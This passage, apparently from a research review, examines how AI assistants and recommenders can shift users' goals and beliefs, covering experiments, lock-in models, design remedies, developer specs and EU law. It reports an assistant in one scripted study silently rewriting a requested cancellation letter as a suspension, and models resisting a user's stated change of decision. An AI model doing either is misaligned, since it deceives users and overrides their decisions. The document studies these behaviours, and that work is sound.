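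The third study tested how people respond to such behaviour. Its 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and worked with an assistant on a letter supporting the start-up. After the main investor pulled out $6,000, all the participants signed a statement that they were withdrawing and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

When the assistant complied, 88% of participants sent the letter cancelling the investment. When it argued or asked permission to give its view, 47% to 61% did. In one condition, it wrote a letter suspending the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change. In that group, 87% sent a letter but only 12% cancelled.

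Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that suspension was what they wanted, so many may have been content with the result. In the group that got the altered letter, 70% ended up preferring suspension, but so did 43% of the group whose assistant complied, so wavering was common even when the assistant did as asked. Participants did not think the assistant that altered the letter was trying to change their minds any more than the one that complied. However, they had no real money at stake.

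### A learned incentive or a failure to update

These results resemble the formal cases of lock-in, in which a system scores outcomes by a person's earlier wishes. But the resemblance doesn't show that training rewarded any of these models for keeping users as they were.

The models seem to have noticed the change, unlike many models in the STALE benchmark. The executive's last message stated the new decision plainly. When the executive later asked for the models' opinions, 268 of the 270 answers took a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did so every time, although it had written every message it was asked to write. The models seem to have recalled the history about equally well but differed in whether they acted on it.

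Several other explanations are possible. A good human adviser might also question a sudden, unexplained reversal. A model could have learned this habit from examples of good advice, or from training that discouraged it from agreeing too readily. The models had also written half of each conversation, so they may have stayed consistent with their earlier text. In any of these cases, the assistant would hold a user to an earlier decision without improving its score.

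A model that was only checking for a mistake should write the message if the executive explained what had changed, but Yang did not test this. Researchers could test whether an incentive can produce the behaviour by training two copies of a model on simulated users and rewarding one more when users stick to earlier decisions. If that copy resisted users' changes of mind more than the other did, the incentive would be the cause.

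Some users welcome this kind of resistance. One programmer in the public reports wanted to learn the design independently and had told an assistant not to supply complete code. When the programmer later asked for it, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Yang doesn't count this as lock-in because the user had authorised it. The definition doesn't specify what an assistant should do when a user, like Alice, explicitly withdraws that authorisation.

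### Trials that last for weeks

The best-known long trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

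On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long they talked, so loneliness may have led to the longer use.

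A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence of a change in what people want. Over the four weeks, the share of participants who would choose to talk to AI about personal matters rose from 32% to 43% in the group with personal conversations and from 25% to 34% in the open-ended group. It barely changed in the non-personal group, which serves as a comparison. In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%.

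In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI system would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The effect held even for people who had originally wanted a human.

Nobody had told the systems to win people over, and some participants may have reasonably concluded that AI was better at this than they had expected. The change would still benefit a company that trains its assistant to get users to come back.

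In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for tasks rather than company. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and also felt more competent and more in control of their lives.

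These effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. The follow-up also lost 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the other, which could have skewed the comparison. But the result is plausible, because some participants described asking friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. An assistant can have this effect without influencing Alice's goals, because if it answers all her questions well, she has fewer reasons to call her sister.

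Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship with less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But people may have turned to a companion because their lives were getting worse.

People also act on what assistants tell them. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but were no better off for it.

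### Help with goals of one's own

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues, one of two that concern career goals. Students, and later a broader online sample, spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that talking to an assistant can alter a long-term goal, but it is hard to say whether the change was bad. People gain something when they drop a plan because a conversation revealed its flaws, but they may not if the conversation merely unsettled them. By Ammann's criterion, the answer would depend on how far participants directed the process themselves, which a commitment score doesn't measure.

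In the other trial, an assistant helped people make progress toward their goals. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked employed adults to set three goals for the coming month. Before setting them, one group talked for about 20 minutes with a career coach based on Claude, another answered written questions on the same topics, and a third had no help. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questions and 3.02 with no help.

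People who used the coach reported clearly more progress than those who got no help, but their lead over those who used a written questionnaire could be due to chance. They did feel more accountable to the coach, and the goals they set with it were more specific. All groups rated their goals as their own to a similar degree. This is some evidence that an assistant can help people act on their goals without replacing those goals, although participants judged their own progress and the analysis covered only 323 of the 517 who started.

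### Lock-in across a whole population

Beliefs could also become fixed across a population even if no AI system models individuals. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a language model learns from what people write, people pick up beliefs from the model, and the next version of the model learns from what they then write.

In one formal model, everyone tries to estimate the same quantity, such as how risky it is to eat fast food every week, and keeps receiving new, imperfect evidence. The AI system combines its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁. Each user then updates their own belief, giving the system's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. Users treat the answer as independent evidence, but it partly reflects what they told the system earlier, so they count their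 own evidence twice.

With *n* users, each trip around the loop multiplies the repeated evidence by

*n*λ₁λ₂

If the number of users multiplied by the two trust weights is below 1, the feedback between users and the AI fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence soon has almost no effect. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, and slightly more trust on either side is enough to cause lock-in.

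The theorem shows that above the threshold, the group won't settle on exactly the right value, though it may come very close. In the model, users' early errors are independent, so with many users they largely cancel out. Lock-in would do more damage if most people began with the same mistake, because later evidence couldn't correct it.

The threshold is also harder to reach for one person with a personal assistant. If Alice's assistant learns only from her, *n* is 1 and lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be above 1, so at least one of the two would have to give the other's belief more weight than its own.

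Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents converged on a position near one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

A study of WildChat, a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. In an analysis that followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

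The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped after the updates. A new version may, for example, attract more of the same requests because it is better at certain tasks. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, and two people can mention abortion equally often while disagreeing about it.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment tests more directly whether people's values become more alike, though only over one session. Conversations with all three assistants moved people in the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that participants converged on a common ranking of values.

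## Designs and rules meant to limit the shaping of users

A remedy can limit a system's ability to steer people, its incentive to do so, how much it acts on that incentive, or how much people are affected. Few existing proposals cover more than one or two of these, and some that weaken the incentive would increase the system's ability to steer people.

### Systems that know less about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on advanced systems with little or no model of human beings. Leaving out such a model is the most direct proposed limit on a system's capacity to shape its users. Their term "human models" is broader than "user models", because it covers anything a system learns about what people in general want, approve of or think.

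One of their reasons is that a system can manipulate people much more easily if it can predict what they will overlook and how they will respond. They also worry that a small bug could turn a system that accurately models people to serve them into one that uses the same model to manipulate them, because the two are close in design.

An AI system's work is also harder to check when the system models people. Suppose a system designs a city's public transport and human reviewers examine the plan. If the system has no information about the reviewers, a plan that looks good to them probably is good, but if it has learned what they like, the plan may look good only for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

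An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve all the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned which flaws reviewers miss, so that they approve half of its bad designs, the chance falls to 18%. Alice has the same problem as the reviewers when she rates an assistant that can predict what she likes to hear.

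The main objection, which Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves, is that a system without human models may not be very useful. A theorem prover can work without a model of Alice, but it can't help her eat better. Even describing the task of a transport system conveys something about the people it serves. Language models also learn from human writing, which makes some model of people almost unavoidable. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop one. Their proposal is therefore more promising for specialised technical systems than for personal assistants.

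Some milder designs let users see, edit and delete what a system has recorded or inferred about them, as with TalkTuner's dashboard. Others warn users before they reveal something, as Attribution Shield does. Deletion also helps against accidental lock-in, because Alice can remove the old note about her strict diet. But the assistant may infer the same thing again from her next message. And correcting mistakes in her profile makes it more accurate, which could make her easier to steer.

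Nor does deleting a user model undo its past influence, any more than switching off X's algorithm did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

### Ignoring what a system gains by changing someone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing a system's incentive to change certain parts of a person's state. They call these parts *delicate*, meaning that deliberate action can easily harm them and that it is hard to write a reward for them. Political opinions are an example, since a designer may have no defensible way to rank them. Under their method, the system gains nothing by changing those opinions, so the designer doesn't have to define good ones.

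For Alice's assistant, a simplified causal diagram has two paths:

reply → quality of the help → rating

reply → Alice's cognitive state → rating

Ordinary training rewards the assistant for both. A *path-specific objective* counts only the first. It scores each possible reply *a* as if Alice's state had developed the way it would have after some default reply *ā*:

ordinary score = E[U(*a*, Z(*a*))]

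path-specific score = E[U(*a*, Z(*ā*))]

Here U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part of Alice's state, and E is the expected value.

Suppose an AI system can give Alice either a frank or a soothing reply about her diet. If her state developed as it would have by default, the frank reply would earn 6 points from her and the soothing one 4. The soothing reply also makes her easier to please, which adds 5 points to her later ratings. Under the ordinary objective, the soothing reply therefore scores higher, by 9 points to 6. The path-specific objective excludes the extra 5 points, so the frank reply scores higher, by 6 to 4.

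This differs from penalising every change in Alice, as the paper illustrates with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. Taking the long path earns 1 point, and taking the short path once the person is in the river earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the robot gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. An assistant with such an objective could adapt to Alice's new tastes after a cooking class, and would have no incentive to keep her from going.

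A path-specific objective can still preserve a change that has already happened. It gives the system no reason to convert a user who is sceptical of conspiracy theories. But if the user already believes them, each decision starts from that present state, so showing more conspiracy content scores best and, as a side effect, keeps the user a believer.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study. They treated users' interests as delicate, but let the recommender keep its incentive to win loyal users by serving them well. Across 100 runs, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

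No version of the recommender stopped users' interests from drifting. Even one that chose articles at random changed the simulated users, because they always became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a recommender can radicalise someone just by picking the articles that best match their present views, if those articles also happen to be radicalising.

Applying the method to real people is harder because it depends on how Alice would have rated later conversations if the soothing reply had left her state unchanged, which nobody can observe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments generally can't determine this beyond a single step without further assumptions. A developer could use a simulation, or treat Alice's present state as fixed, but either could be wrong.

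This approach also makes systems less useful. If a tutor's designers treat a student's beliefs as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for the later benefits of teaching her anything. Someone therefore has to decide which beliefs the system may try to change, which brings back part of the problem of defining legitimate influence.

### Penalising unwanted shifts

A developer can instead lower a recommender's score when it shifts users' preferences away from what they would otherwise have been. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts how users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. The developer can then look for worrying changes before release, or train the recommender to avoid them.

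Both uses require a baseline. Carroll and colleagues list some *safe shifts*, which are ways preferences could develop that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all, and another is the change that would occur if a recommender showed the person random items. The training objective then scores whatever the person chooses by their preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random recommender, and adds the three scores.

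The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they could see. The results were:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

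The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement (first column) by driving users towards one small region of possible preferences, where their choices were easier to predict. The choices they ended up making had almost no value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but with a long horizon engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Compared with the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, the loss was about 8%. A company would probably notice either loss. The gains in the other two columns are less surprising than they look, because the penalised recommenders were trained to raise those scores. The experiment shows that a recommender can be trained to follow the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty measures what is good for people.

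On a real platform, developers can't see users' true preferences, so they have to rely on the predictive model for both training and evaluation. When the researchers did this without the penalty, the model's estimate of the recommender's total score was 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they greatly overstated the score of the one that changed users more.

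The random baseline is also questionable. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users' preferences under the recommender with how preferences would evolve in someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over what to watch. A random feed removes the recommender's selection but still influences people. For an assistant, a random baseline hardly makes sense, since random replies would be useless.

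To penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences, a company has to build a model that predicts how people will change in response to what they see. The company could later use the same model to manipulate users by choosing content that changes them in profitable ways, so the method's safety depends on controls over who may use the model.

Short horizons and ParetoUD also aim at the incentive, but the first can favour clickbait and the second often permits very little.

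### What the developers have promised

Developers also publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave. In these, they mostly address the pursuit of influence over users, by asking assistants not to manipulate people even if doing so would earn a better score.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a document by Askell and Carlsmith that it uses in training Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion. It also says that Claude should encourage independent thinking, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions through selective emphasis. One reason it gives is that an assistant that nudges everyone it talks to towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

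The constitution treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. This test helps catch many hidden tactics but, like Christman's test of autonomy, it works less well when the influence is slow and leaves Alice with no objection to it.

Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term flourishing, and these conflict when Alice asks for a burger. Claude can voice a concern, but should generally respect the user's decision. That favours ordering the burger, perhaps after mentioning her earlier instruction to refuse such requests, though that instruction was also her own decision. The constitution leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgement. Manipulation isn't on its short list of absolute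 prohibitions, which includes helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. If OpenAI keeps to this, its assistant would have less incentive to change Alice, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it does.

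An October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added guidance on user models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a case almost identical to Alice's. The model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

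This directly opposes what Yang called relational schema lock-in. The new guidance also tells the model not to generalise too much from what it knows about someone. But in Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation smoother, but Alice might not be able to tell that an old note had shaped the answer. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with hard cases.

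In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists abilities at which its models would need stronger safeguards. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at large scale. The threshold therefore applies more clearly to people who would use a model to manipulate others than to a model that learned to please its own users. A model could also do a great deal of minor harm and stay below the threshold.

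### How anyone can tell whether the promises hold

Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec, using a few short scenarios for each of as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more often, but that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. Training may lag behind a revision to the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no set of training examples covers every situation.

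A few representative scenarios could easily miss the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced. Suppose a model manipulates only the 2% of users who are easiest to exploit. A test with 50 randomly chosen simulated users has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. A much larger test would include some, but the model would still pass with about 98% of users. Testers therefore need to include vulnerable users deliberately and report the results for them separately.

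Anthropic says it will be open about where Claude falls short, including in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Outside studies have also found shortcomings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of the requests from Yang's simulated executive, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to respect users' decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. An instruction to be accurate can reduce such harm, but only if whoever runs the model chooses to give it.

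Testing a model against Google DeepMind's threshold requires experiments on people, like the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. These experiments come closer to measuring effects than scenario tests do, but they are expensive, and a developer would have to repeat them for different subjects and countries.

None of these tests follows the same users for long enough to show whether an assistant gradually changes them. A developer could test this by randomly giving some users a version with less memory or less training on user ratings, then comparing the groups after six months. The developer would need users' consent and would have to compare more than satisfaction, since both versions would be designed to satisfy users.

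### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal, whatever the developer has promised. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

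A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

The law mainly concerns effects, but the word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether it covers a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that it can. They mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback when those techniques earn approval. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts could read the article more narrowly.

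The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August of that year, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they would have to show what a person would have decided without the system. The technical proposals lack the same baseline, and in enforcement cases the company is likely to hold the evidence.

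Slow or mild changes are the hardest to bring under the law. If Alice's assistant makes her slightly less careful about her diet each week, perhaps no single conversation appreciably impairs her judgement, and her health may not suffer for years. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but only in connection with exploiting vulnerabilities, and being anxious in the evenings isn't obviously one of those it lists. A false memory that never affects a decision falls outside the ban. Lock-in is also hard to cover, because the person may go on making the same decisions as before.

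Small losses can also add up across many people. If an assistant got ten million users to spend an extra €5 a month, no individual would suffer significant harm, but together they would lose €600 million a year. A regulator might argue that this harms them as a group, since the article covers groups as well as individuals. A much broader ban could also restrict ordinary advertising, health campaigns and good tutors, because they change what people decide too. Under the preamble, common and lawful commercial practices shouldn't count as manipulative in themselves.

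### Who may inherit a user model

A company's promise about how it will use what it knows about people may not hold if the company fails. The companion service Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

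Keeping the service running is convenient for people who are attached to their companions, and it makes the sale less alarming than one to an unrelated advertiser. But the new owner gets the capacity to shape users that the old one built up, and may have quite different incentives. Someone who told a companion about a bereavement chose to confide in that service and had no say in who later bought it.

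A court or legislature could require a buyer to ask each user for permission again, or to use the data only for its original purpose. Either rule would make the data worth less to a buyer, so creditors would recover less. Deleting the chats would go further, but users would lose the history that personalized their companion, and any model already trained on those chats could retain some of the information in them.
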